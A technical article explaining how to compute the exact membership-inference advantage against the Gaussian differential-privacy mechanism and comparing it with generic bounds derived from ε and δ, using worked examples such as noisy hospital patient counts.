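# Membership-inference advantage under the Gaussian mechanism: exact risk compared with generic differential privacy bounds

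## Differential privacy, the Gaussian mechanism and the membership test

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation may depend on any one person's data. Hospitals, census offices and companies that train machine-learning models use it to publish information about a group without exposing its members. They meet the limit by adding random noise. Two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), set how strict the limit is. Smaller values give more privacy but, for a given kind of release, require more noise.

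Neither ε nor δ is easy to interpret as a risk. Analysts often translate them into one using membership inference, an attack that tries to guess from the published output whether a particular person's record was used to produce it. An analyst can use ε and δ alone to bound the attacker's success against any algorithm with those parameters, or calculate how well the best attack does against the algorithm that actually ran. For the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise, the best attack is often several times weaker than the bound allows.

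### A noisy patient count

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients had a certain diagnosis last year. The true count is 123, and an outsider already knows 122 of those patients and wonders about one more person. The exact count would reveal whether that person had the diagnosis. So the hospital instead publishes a noisy count using a mechanism, which is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and releases an output.

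The outsider is uncertain which of two datasets was used, D₀ without the person's record or D₁ with it. Datasets that differ by one added or removed record are called neighbours. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* lists this relation as "add-or-remove", or unbounded differential privacy. Some authors instead define neighbours as datasets of the same size in which one record replaces another. The choice affects the numerical limits. In *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) double a limit on attack success to convert it from add-or-remove to replacement, which can push it past 1, too high to rule out any attack.

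The amount of noise the hospital needs depends on the sensitivity, Δ, which is the largest change that one record can make to the value before the hospital adds noise. For a count, Δ = 1. For the total number of days that patients spent in hospital, Δ is the longest stay the hospital allows in the sum, such as 30 days if it counts longer stays as 30. When the value is a list of numbers, Δ for Gaussian noise is the Euclidean length of the largest possible change. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) proposed scaling the noise to Δ in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy. They used noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution.

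The Gaussian mechanism releases M(D) = f(D) + Z, where f(D) is the true value and Z is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With σ = 5, it might release the count of 123 as 126.4.

A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ (in either order) and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

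The original definition had no δ, but Gaussian noise requires one, as the patient count shows. At a released value t, the probability density with the person in the data, divided by the density with the person out, is exp((t − 122.5)/σ²). With σ = 5, a release of 126.4 gives a ratio of about 1.17, so the person's presence makes that number only 17% more likely. But the ratio grows without limit as t increases, so no finite ε bounds it for every t. It passes e, about 2.72, at t = 147.5. A release that high has a probability of about one in two million even when the person is in the data. The noisy count therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and a δ of one in two million, which allows for the rare releases where the ratio exceeds e. A smaller δ would also suffice.

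The definition limits only the difference that one record makes, so an attacker can still learn about people in general. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom the attacker knows to be a smoker. If a study links smoking to lung disease, the attacker can conclude that Alice is at high risk, whether or not she took part in the study.

### The attacker's test

Membership inference is a statistical test. The attacker sees the output and chooses between two hypotheses, which *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) sets out in the standard form:

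- H₀: the output came from M(D₀), so the record was out.
- H₁: the output came from M(D₁), so the record was in.

The usual attacker in this literature is the strong adversary, who knows the mechanism (including σ), the target record and every other record in the dataset, and has to determine only whether the target record is in the dataset too. This is a strong assumption, but it is useful because a limit on the strong adversary also limits everyone who knows less. Bernau, Keller and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Quantifying Identifiability to Choose and Audit ε in Differentially Private Deep Learning*. If an attacker who knows only the target record, the size of the dataset and the distribution of the records could succeed, the strong adversary could give that attacker those facts, copy the answer and succeed too. They also point out that the assumption is sometimes close to reality,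 as in federated learning, where several data owners train one model together by sharing updates and any participant can see the joint updates.

An attack is then a rule that turns each output into a guess. Two rates describe it:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of guessing "in" when the record is in.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of guessing "in" when the record is out.

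With σ = 5, the rule "guess 'in' if the released count is above 130" has a true positive rate of 8.1% and a false positive rate of 5.5%. Lowering the threshold to 125 raises these rates to 34.5% and 27.4%. In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) write the definition of differential privacy as two conditions on these rates that every attack must obey: TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and FPR ≤ e^ε · TPR + δ. With ε = 1, a false positive rate of 5.5% would allow a true positive rate of up to 14.9%, nearly twice the 8.1% achieved with the threshold at 130.

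The advantage of an attack is TPR − FPR, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right. The advantage is 0.026 with the threshold at 130 and 0.070 with the threshold at 125.

Advantage is also a rescaled accuracy. Mahloujifar and colleagues define it through a game:

1. The attacker picks a dataset and a target record.
2. A challenger flips a fair coin to decide whether to add the record.
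3. The challenger runs the mechanism and hands over the output.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

Because the coin is fair, the attacker faces each hypothesis half the time, and

accuracy = ½ · TPR + ½ · (1 − FPR).

Doubling this accuracy and subtracting 1 gives TPR − FPR, so advantage = 2 × accuracy − 1. The attack with the threshold at 125 therefore guesses correctly about 53.5% of the time. The identity depends on the even odds. If only one person in a thousand has the diagnosis, someone who always guesses "out" is right 99.9% of the time but has an advantage of 0.

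### The best possible advantage

A rule with no randomness of its own amounts to a set A of outputs on which the attacker guesses "in". Write P₁ for the distribution of outputs with the record in and P₀ for the distribution with it out. The true positive rate is P₁(A), the false positive rate is P₀(A), and the advantage is P₁(A) − P₀(A). The best attack picks the set that makes this difference largest, and the largest such difference is by definition the total variation distance between the two distributions:

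TV(P₁, P₀) = the maximum over all sets A of P₁(A) − P₀(A).

The total variation distance is strictly a supremum, since definitions of this kind do not always have a maximum, but here the maximum exists and is reached by the set of all outputs that are more likely with the record in than with it out. Randomising the decision does not help the attacker, because a randomised rule is an average of fixed rules and cannot beat the best of them. Processing the output further does not help either, because, as Mahloujifar and colleagues note, applying a function to the output cannot increase the total variation distance. For example, the attacker gains nothing if the hospital rounds 126.4 to 126.

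For outputs that come in separate values, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A real system for patient counts gives a small example. Researchers use a tool called SHRINE to count patients across ENACT, a network of electronic health records. According to *Estimating the incidence and risk factors of postpartum hemorrhage*, SHRINE blurs each count by adding or subtracting up to 10 and then rounding to the nearest multiple of five. Suppose that the shift is a whole number and that all 21 values from −10 to 10 are equally likely (the real distribution may differ). With true counts of 122 and 123, the probabilities are:

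| Returned count | Person out (true count 122) | Person in (true count 123) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1/21 | 0 |
| 115 | 5/21 | 5/21 |
| 120 | 5/21 | 5/21 |
| 125 | 5/21 | 5/21 |
| 130 | 5/21 | 5/21 |
| 135 | 0 | 1/21 |

Half the sum of the differences is ½ · (1/21 + 1/21) = 1/21, or about 0.048. An attacker can reach that figure by guessing "in" only when the output is 135, which gives a true positive rate of 1/21 and a false positive rate of 0. Guessing "in" on everything except 110 does equally well, with rates of 1 and 20/21. No rule does better, because the four values in the middle are equally likely whether the target is in or out.

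The attacker's advantage is only 0.048, and most of the time the attacker learns nothing, but a returned count of 135 proves that the person is in the data. That output is possible with one dataset and impossible with the other, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of its two probabilities, and δ must be at least 1/21 for this pair of datasets, whatever the ε. If the true counts are instead 120 and 121, the total variation distance is still 1/21, but no output is conclusive, and the largest ratio between an output's two probabilities is only 3/2.

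Dwork and colleagues chose to limit probability ratios rather than total variation distance for a similar reason. They consider a mechanism that publishes each record in full with some small probability p. The total variation distance between neighbours is only p, but on a large dataset the mechanism publishes some people's full records every time it runs. They call this a "lottery" and reject it. The same objection applies to advantage, which averages over the random noise, so a small chance of revealing membership with certainty can produce the same advantage as frequent slight hints.

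### Three meanings of "worst case"

Differential privacy is known as a worst-case guarantee, a phrase that can mean three different things. Much of the confusion about attack success comes from failing to distinguish these meanings.

"Worst case" can mean the worst attacker, who uses the best possible guessing rule for a fixed mechanism and a fixed pair of neighbouring datasets, even if nobody would know how to compute that rule in practice. Dwork and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's computing power. The total variation distance is the worst case in this sense.

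"Worst case" can mean the worst case over datasets, which takes the pair of neighbouring datasets that is easiest to tell apart. This ignores the fact that the same mechanism protects different people to different degrees. If a person never had the diagnosis, the true count is the same with or without their record, and the attacker's advantage is 0. If they did have it, the count changes by 1, the maximum. In the total of hospital days, a person who stayed for four days changes the sum by 4, but the hospital set its noise for a 30-day stay. Bernau and colleagues observe that the records in model training are usually similar, so the actual difference one record makes may be far smaller than the sensitivity.

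Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, combine the worst attacker and the worst data in one definition:

η(M) = the supremum of TPR − FPR over all neighbouring datasets and all attacks.

This is the exact advantage of the mechanism M.

Finally, "worst case" can mean the worst mechanism. In the words of Dwork and colleagues, a given ε "specifies a set of acceptable algorithms". They show two ways to release the same count at the same ε, one that randomises every person's answer separately and one that adds Laplace noise to the total, and for n people the error of the first is larger by a factor of roughly √n. Somebody who knows only ε and δ does not know which algorithm in the set ran. A limit that person can rely on has to cover the leakiest one:

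generic bound(ε, δ) = the supremum of η(M) over every mechanism M that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

The generic bound can therefore never be lower than the exact advantage, and it can be much higher. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* gives the example of a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If we ignore that the noise is Gaussian, we have to allow for an attack that wrongly guesses "in" and wrongly guesses "out" about 12% of the time each, for an advantage of about 0.76. The best attack on the actual mechanism, at the point where its two error rates are equal, makes each error about 40% of the time, for an advantage of about 0.2. Both calculations assume the same noise and the same attacker knowledge. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, call the current practice of reporting such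 guarantees "incomplete and potentially misleading".

The exact advantage is the worst case over attackers and datasets for one specified mechanism. Fixing the mechanism assumes nothing in the hospital's favour, because the hospital and the strong adversary both know which mechanism the hospital ran. However, the 0.2 figure applies only to Gaussian noise of that particular size. Another mechanism with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ could have an advantage of up to about 0.76.

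## Bounds that hold for every mechanism

The limit of about 0.76 for ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ depends only on those two values. Researchers developed the formula for it in stages, and some papers still quote the early versions, which are much weaker.

### A bound from one inequality

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved the bound that later work set out to improve. Their attacker is weaker than the strong adversary: it receives a trained model and one record, and knows only the size of the training set and the population the records came from. A coin flip decides whether the record comes from the training set or is a fresh draw from the population.

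The proof first turns this game into a comparison of neighbouring datasets. The training records are independent draws from one population. Asking about a fresh record is therefore statistically the same as swapping a fresh record into the training set, training on the altered set, and asking about the record that dropped out. So the two sides of the coin differ by one replaced record, which is the kind of change that differential privacy limits. With δ = 0, the definition gives

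TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR.

Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides gives

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) · FPR.

The false positive rate is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so

advantage ≤ e^ε − 1.

The same three-line proof works for the strong adversary without the swapping argument, because this adversary compares two neighbouring datasets from the start. An appendix to *Privacy in Practice* (2022), a study of COVID-19 detection in X-ray images, extends the proof to δ > 0 and obtains the bound e^ε − 1 + δ.

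For ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105, which is informative. No attack can have an advantage above 1, so the bound becomes uninformative once it reaches 1, at ε = ln 2 (about 0.69). According to Kulynych and colleagues, people who train models privately usually choose an ε between 2 and 10. At ε = 2, the bound is already about 6.4.

The last step of the proof greatly weakens the bound by setting the false positive rate to 1. An attacker who guesses "in" whatever the output has that rate, but their advantage is 0. Bernau and colleagues point out that an attacker who picks the likelier dataset has a false positive rate of 0.5 if the noise is infinite and a much lower rate otherwise.

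The proof in *That which we call private* (2019) derives a tighter bound from the same inequality by solving it for the false positive rate, which must be at least e^−ε · (TPR − δ). The advantage is then at most (1 − e^−ε) · TPR + δe^−ε, and setting the true positive rate to 1 gives 1 − e^−ε + δe^−ε. This bound stays below 1 for every ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 0 it is 0.63. To reach 0.63, an attacker would have to identify every member while misclassifying only 37% of non-members. No attack on a mechanism with ε = 1 and δ = 0 can do this, but proving it requires a second inequality.

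### Using both inequalities

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, treat the definition as a limit on the two errors an attacker can make. One is the false positive rate. The other is the false negative rate, FNR = 1 − TPR, which is the probability of guessing "out" when the record is in. The definition covers every set of outputs and both orders of the two datasets, so it applies to each attack twice:

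- For the outputs on which the attacker guesses "in", the familiar condition TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ rearranges to e^ε · FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − δ.
- For the outputs on which the attacker guesses "out", 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ. Rearranged, this is FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

Kairouz and colleagues prove that a mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when both conditions hold for all attacks and all neighbouring datasets, so expressing the guarantee as error rates loses no information. Under the second condition, an attack that identifies every member, and so has a false negative rate of 0, must have a false positive rate of at least 1 − δ.

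Adding the two conditions gives

(1 + e^ε) · (FPR + FNR) ≥ 2(1 − δ).

The advantage is 1 − (FPR + FNR), so

advantage ≤ 1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) = (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Kairouz and colleagues state the result as a bound on total variation distance. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) uses the addition above to derive it as a bound on membership advantage, and shows that it also holds in the game of Yeom and colleagues. The algebra is the same whether neighbouring datasets differ by an added record or a replaced one, as long as ε and δ are defined for the same kind of neighbour as in the attack.

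If an attack meets both conditions with equality, its error rates both equal (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 2 that is 11.9%, which is the "about 12%" in Kulynych's example.

With δ near 0, the three bounds compare as follows:

| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^−ε | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 39% | 24% |
| 1 | no limit | 63% | 46% |
| 2 | no limit | 86% | 76% |
| 4 | no limit | 98% | 96% |
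| 8 | no limit | 99.97% | 99.9% |

For small ε, the sharper bound is about ε/2 and the other two are about ε, so the second inequality halves the bound. The improvement matters less as ε grows. The δ term adds 2δ/(e^ε + 1), which is never more than δ, so a δ of 10⁻⁵ would change no figure in the table.

Humphries and colleagues conclude that an ε of 10 or more gives no worst-case protection against membership inference and that an ε of about 1 gives intermediate protection. They also write that values from 0.01 to 0.1 "completely thwart" such attacks. This slightly overstates the protection, because the bound still allows an advantage of 5% at ε = 0.1.

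### The attacker's belief after one output

A patient may care less about the average that advantage measures than about how sure an attacker could become after seeing one particular release. If the attacker starts from even odds and sees the output y, Bayes' rule gives

belief that the record is in = 1 / (1 + P₀(y)/P₁(y)),

where P₁(y) and P₀(y) are the probabilities (or densities) of y with the record in and out. With δ = 0, P₁(y) is at most e^ε times P₀(y) for every y, so the belief is at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). For the five values of ε in the table, that is 62%, 73%, 88%, 98% and 99.97%. These are also the highest accuracies that the sharper bound allows, since accuracy is (1 + advantage)/2.

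Whatever the attacker's prior odds, the output can multiply them by at most e^ε. When ε = 2, an attacker who initially assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a record being in the dataset can reach only about 0.7%.

With δ above 0, the belief limit no longer holds for every output, because the definition allows some outputs a higher ratio, or even an infinite one. Bernau and colleagues state that the limit still holds with probability 1 − δ. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) explains why this is too strong as a general reading of ε and δ. The smallest δ that a mechanism satisfies is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the outputs whose ratio exceeds e^ε. The weight is near 0 for an output whose ratio is barely above e^ε and reaches 1 only if the ratio is infinite. The probability that the ratio exceeds e^ε is therefore at least this δ and can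 be far higher.

In the hospital's noisy count, for example, the ratio exceeds e for releases above 147.5. Such a release has probability 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ with the person in the data and 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ with the person out. The smallest δ at ε = 1 is the first probability minus e times the second, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. So when the person is in the data, the attacker's belief passes 73% very rarely, but about 27 times as often as it would if δ were the probability of that happening.

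A correct statement needs a somewhat higher limit on belief and its own failure probability. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, give a conversion. For any ε′ larger than ε, the ratio stays between e^−ε′ and e^ε′ except with probability at most

δ′ = δ(1 + e^−ε′)/(1 − e^(ε−ε′)).

For ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, choosing ε′ = 2.1 raises the limit on belief from 88.1% to 89.1%, with a failure probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Choosing ε′ = 4 lowers the failure probability to at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ but raises the limit on belief to 98.2%. When Sørensen and colleagues simulated the Gaussian mechanism, their belief bounds failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory allowed.

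The bound on advantage holds without such an exception. Advantage depends on the probabilities of sets of outputs, which the definition limits directly, and the bound already includes δ.

### Randomised response and its leaking version

Some mechanisms reach the sharper bound, so no proof can lower it. The simplest is randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes give a false answer on purpose. Suppose a computer answers the question "Is this person in the data?" truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely when the person is in the data as when they are not, and a "no" is three times as likely when they are not as when they are. The mechanism therefore satisfies the definition with e^ε = 3, or ε of about 1.1, and δ = 0.

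An attacker who simply believes the answer has a true positive rate of 3/4 and a false positive rate of 1/4, for an advantage of 1/2. The bound is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), also 1/2. For any other ε, the computer tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and the advantage is

e^ε/(1 + e^ε) − 1/(1 + e^ε) = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

Kairouz and colleagues show that a more ordinary mechanism, adding geometric noise to a count, also reaches the bound. Geometric noise is a whole-number version of Laplace noise that shifts the count by k with probability (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) · e^(−ε|k|). Suppose the true count is 122 without the person and 123 with them, and the attacker guesses "in" when the released count is 123 or more. If the person is in, the attacker guesses "in" when the shift is at least 0, which has probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If the person is out, the shift must be at least 1, which has probability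 1/(1 + e^ε). These probabilities are the same as the two rates of randomised response, and with ε = 1 they are 73% and 27%.

For δ above 0, Kairouz and colleagues use a version of randomised response that leaks. With probability δ it reveals the true answer and makes clear that it is doing so. Otherwise it gives an ordinary randomised answer. The table shows the probabilities for e^ε = 3 and δ = 0.1, a far larger δ than anyone should choose, so that its effect is visible:

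| Output | Person out | Person in |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly out" | 0.1 | 0 |
| "Probably out" | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| "Probably in" | 0.225 | 0.675 |
| "Certainly in" | 0 | 0.1 |

An attacker who guesses "in" on the last two outputs has a true positive rate of 0.775 and a false positive rate of 0.225. At that false positive rate, the definition allows a true positive rate of at most 3 × 0.225 + 0.1 = 0.775. The attacker's advantage is 0.775 − 0.225 = 0.55, which equals the bound (3 − 1 + 0.2)/(3 + 1).

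The same calculation works for any ε and δ. Ghazi and Issa (2023), in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, write the bound as

δ + (1 − δ) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

which equals the earlier formula and describes this mechanism term by term. With probability δ the attacker learns the answer, and the rest of the time the attacker has the advantage that randomised response allows.

Kairouz and colleagues also prove a stronger sense in which the leaking version is the worst mechanism in the class. For any other mechanism with the same ε and δ, and any two neighbouring datasets, someone who sees only the leaking version's output can add randomness to it and get an output distributed exactly as the other mechanism's would be. Any attack on the other mechanism therefore works at least as well on the leaking one. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026),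 which covers mechanisms that satisfy several pairs of ε and δ at once, still builds proofs on outputs that reveal which dataset was used.

### Why one mechanism can fall well short

A mechanism reaches the bound with δ = 0 only if every output has a likelihood ratio of exactly e^ε or e^−ε, the most informative values ε permits. The Laplace mechanism doesn't meet this condition. If the hospital adds Laplace noise to its count, the best attacker guesses "in" above 122.5. The false positive rate is then ½e^(−ε/2) and the true positive rate is 1 − ½e^(−ε/2), so the advantage is 1 − e^(−ε/2), as Ghazi and Issa also find. For ε = 1 that is 39%, against a bound of 46%, and for ε = 2 it is 63%, against 76%. The advantage is below the bound because releases between 122 and 123 are weaker evidence than ε permits. Geometric noise takes only whole-number values, so it never produces such a release from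 a whole-number count.

When δ is above 0, the bound must also allow for outputs that reveal with certainty whether a record was in the data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that most (ε, δ) mechanisms used in practice cannot produce such an output. For a given mechanism, therefore, it may be that no attack can achieve the pair of error rates at which the bound is exact, as *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) also cautions.

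The hospital's Gaussian count with σ = 5 satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, and the best attack on it has an advantage of about 0.08. A count with geometric noise at ε = 1 satisfies the definition with the same parameters, but the best attack on it has an advantage of 0.46. The Gaussian count is much noisier, with a standard deviation of 5 rather than about 1.4, but ε and δ do not reflect that difference, so the bound of 0.46 is nearly six times the best attack's actual advantage on the Gaussian count.

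## The exact advantage against the Gaussian mechanism

The best attack on the hospital's count has an advantage of about 0.08, which is the total variation distance between two normal distributions. A few lines of algebra give this distance for Gaussian noise, although Mahloujifar and colleagues write that it is not clear how to calculate it in general.

### A threshold halfway between the two means

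The best attacker guesses "in" whenever the density ratio (record in over record out) is above 1. For the hospital's count, that means every release above 122.5, the midpoint between the two possible true counts, 122 and 123. The two bell curves cross there because they have the same width.

Write Φ(x) for the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at most x. The two rates of the attack are then:

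- If the person is in the data, the release is above 122.5 when the noise is above −0.5, so the true positive rate is Φ(0.5/σ).
- If the person is out, the noise has to be above 0.5, so the false positive rate is Φ(−0.5/σ), which equals 1 − Φ(0.5/σ).

Subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate gives an advantage of 2Φ(0.5/σ) − 1. With σ = 5, the true positive rate is 54.0%, the false positive rate is 46.0% and the advantage is 0.080. The thresholds at 125 and 130 gave advantages of only 0.070 and 0.026.

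The 0.5 in this formula is half of the amount by which the record changes the true value. If a record changes the value by D, the advantage is 2Φ(D/2σ) − 1. This increases with D, so the neighbouring datasets that are easiest to tell apart are those that differ by the full sensitivity Δ. The exact advantage of the Gaussian mechanism is therefore

η = 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1.

For total hospital days, where Δ = 30, the hospital would need σ = 150 to hold the advantage to the same 8%. The 8% applies to a patient who stayed 30 days or more. For a patient who stayed four days, the same noise limits the advantage to 1.1%.

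Bernau and colleagues point out that the threshold does not depend on the noise. With σ = 50 instead of σ = 5, an attacker still guesses "in" above 122.5 but is wrong more often, so the advantage falls to 0.8%.

### Releases of many numbers

Suppose the hospital publishes four counts, each with independent noise of σ = 5, and one patient can add 1 to all four. The sensitivity is the Euclidean length of that change, √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The formula gives an advantage of 2Φ(0.2) − 1, or 15.9%.

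The attacker can achieve this advantage using only the sum of the four releases. The patient's presence raises the expected sum by 4, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 5 × √4 = 10. The best threshold for the sum is 2 above its expected value without the patient, and the advantage is 2Φ(2/10) − 1, as before.

The same reduction works for a release of any length, including the millions of numbers in a gradient, the list of adjustments that one step of model training computes. The two possible true values are points in space, a distance D apart. Independent Gaussian noise with the same σ in every coordinate spreads equally in all directions, so the attacker can rotate the axes until the first one runs through both points. Along every other axis, the output has the same distribution whether the record is in or out, and its noise is independent of the noise along the first axis,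 so those coordinates give the attacker no information about membership. The attacker needs only the first coordinate, a single number whose mean shifts by D when the record is included and whose noise has standard deviation σ.

The number of dimensions therefore matters only through the sensitivity. If the noise is wider in some directions than in others, the argument still works, but the analyst has to measure the distance between the two points relative to the noise in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which Bernau and colleagues use in their proof.

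Δ also depends on the type of neighbour. If a computation adds up vectors of length at most C, adding one record moves the sum by at most C. Replacing a record can move it by 2C, because the old and new vectors may point in opposite directions. An analyst can calculate the advantage under replacement by setting Δ to 2C in the formula. The result never exceeds 1, whereas doubling the advantage for adding a record can give a value above 1.

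### The parameter μ

The formula depends on Δ and σ only through their ratio, μ = Δ/σ, so

η = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

For small μ, the advantage is about 0.4μ. It is 38% at μ = 1, 68% at μ = 2 and 95% at μ = 4. The hospital's count has μ = 0.2.

In *A Unified Interpretation of the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Kaissis, Knolle and colleagues (2022) call the same ratio the sensitivity index and compare it to a signal-to-noise ratio, with the record's influence as the signal. They show that the index determines all the privacy properties of the Gaussian mechanism, including every pair of ε and δ that it satisfies.

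The name μ comes from *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019), which defines privacy by comparison with a simple problem: deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if detecting any one record from its output is at least as hard as this. For the Gaussian mechanism and the worst pair of datasets, the two problems are equally hard, because the attacker can turn the output into such a number by subtracting the true value computed without the record and dividing by σ. Other mechanisms can satisfy μ-GDP too, and for them 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 is an upper limit on the advantage.

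*Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026) restates the result that σ = Δ/μ gives μ-GDP in any number of dimensions, but writes the parameter as ε, so readers can mistake it for the usual ε. A Gaussian mechanism with 1-GDP has an advantage of 38%, while one with ε = 1 in the usual sense and δ = 10⁻⁵ has an advantage of at most about 11%.

The single parameter also describes attacks that use other thresholds. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, says that the best test at any false positive rate guesses "in" when the density ratio exceeds some cut-off. For Gaussian noise that ratio always rises with the released value, so every best test is a simple threshold, and the highest possible true positive rate is

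TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For the hospital's count, a false positive rate of 5.5% gives a true positive rate of 8.1%, which is what the threshold at 130 achieved. That attack was already the best one at its own false positive rate. It has a low advantage because its threshold is far from the midpoint.

Kaissis and colleagues prefer to report the area under this curve, Φ(μ/√2), which is the probability that an output produced with the record included exceeds an independent output produced without it. For the hospital, this area is 55.6%, while the best attacker's accuracy is 54.0%. The two figures are close enough to confuse, but the area is based on comparing a pair of outputs, and an attacker normally sees only one.

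### How much noise ε and δ require

Many organisations start from a chosen ε and δ, and then have to find a σ that satisfies them. The classical formula is

σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

The classical noise formula for the Gaussian mechanism is easy to use, but the theorem behind it covers only ε below 1. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) showed that the formula adds more noise than necessary when ε is small and too little to guarantee the stated privacy when ε is large enough.

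The classical proof uses the privacy loss, which is the natural logarithm of the density ratio at the output. When the record is in the data, the privacy loss of the Gaussian mechanism on the worst pair is normally distributed with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. To find a σ at which this loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the proof replaces the normal tail probability with a simpler upper bound, which produces the square root and logarithm.

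Both steps waste privacy. Outputs with a loss above ε have some probability even when the record is out, and only the excess over e^ε times that probability has to fit within δ. Balle and Wang keep this second probability and calculate both without approximation. Their condition is

Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ) ≤ δ.

The first Φ is the probability that the loss exceeds ε when the record is included, and the second is the probability of the same outputs when it is excluded. A Gaussian mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if this inequality holds. The left-hand side increases with μ, so if the inequality holds at the full sensitivity, it holds for every pair of neighbours.

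For the hospital's count, with ε = 1 and σ = 5, the smallest valid δ is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Ignoring the second term gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. The classical formula, solved for δ, gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 265 times the smallest valid δ for the same noise.

At ε = 0 the condition becomes 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 ≤ δ, so the exact advantage equals the smallest δ that the mechanism satisfies at ε = 0. The classical formula cannot give this result because the noise it requires grows without bound as ε approaches 0. Balle and Wang prove that σ = Δ/(2δ) is enough at ε = 0.

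No simple formula solves the exact condition for σ, but bisection can find the value. The table compares the two methods for δ = 10⁻⁵. Its last column gives the δ that the classical σ achieves, calculated from the exact condition.

| ε | Classical σ | Exact σ | True δ with the classical σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.84Δ | 3.73Δ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.42Δ | 1.99Δ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1.21Δ | 1.08Δ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
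| 8 | 0.606Δ | 0.600Δ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 0.484Δ | 0.500Δ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

At ε = 1, the classical σ makes the noise variance 1.7 times as large as necessary. Balle and Wang report a factor of at least 1.4 for values of ε near 1. The excess shrinks as ε grows, and between ε = 8 and ε = 9 the classical σ becomes too small. At ε = 10, the true δ is more than twice the stated one. Private model training usually uses values of ε from 2 to 10, so an organisation that applies the classical formula near the top of that range can publish a guarantee that its mechanism does not meet.

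The shortfall arises because the formula makes σ proportional to 1/ε. This makes μ proportional to ε and the average privacy loss, μ²/2, proportional to ε², so the average loss exceeds ε when ε is large enough. Balle and Wang prove that for any δ of practical interest σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε), which falls more slowly than 1/ε. Replacing 1.25 with another constant therefore cannot make the classical formula work for every ε.

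### A theorem based on the classical σ

Bernau and colleagues derive the advantage 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1 in the same way as above, with a boundary halfway between the two means. They then insert the classical σ to obtain a limit in terms of ε and δ:

advantage ≤ 2Φ(ε / (2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)))) − 1.

This bound is exact for a Gaussian mechanism whose σ comes from the classical formula, but they present it as tight for the (ε, δ)-differentially private Gaussian mechanism. Some Gaussian mechanisms satisfy the same ε and δ with less noise. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem gives an advantage of 8.2%, but a mechanism with σ = 3.73Δ also satisfies these values, and the best attack on it has an advantage of 10.7%. Someone who knows only ε, δ and that the noise was Gaussian has to assume the higher figure.

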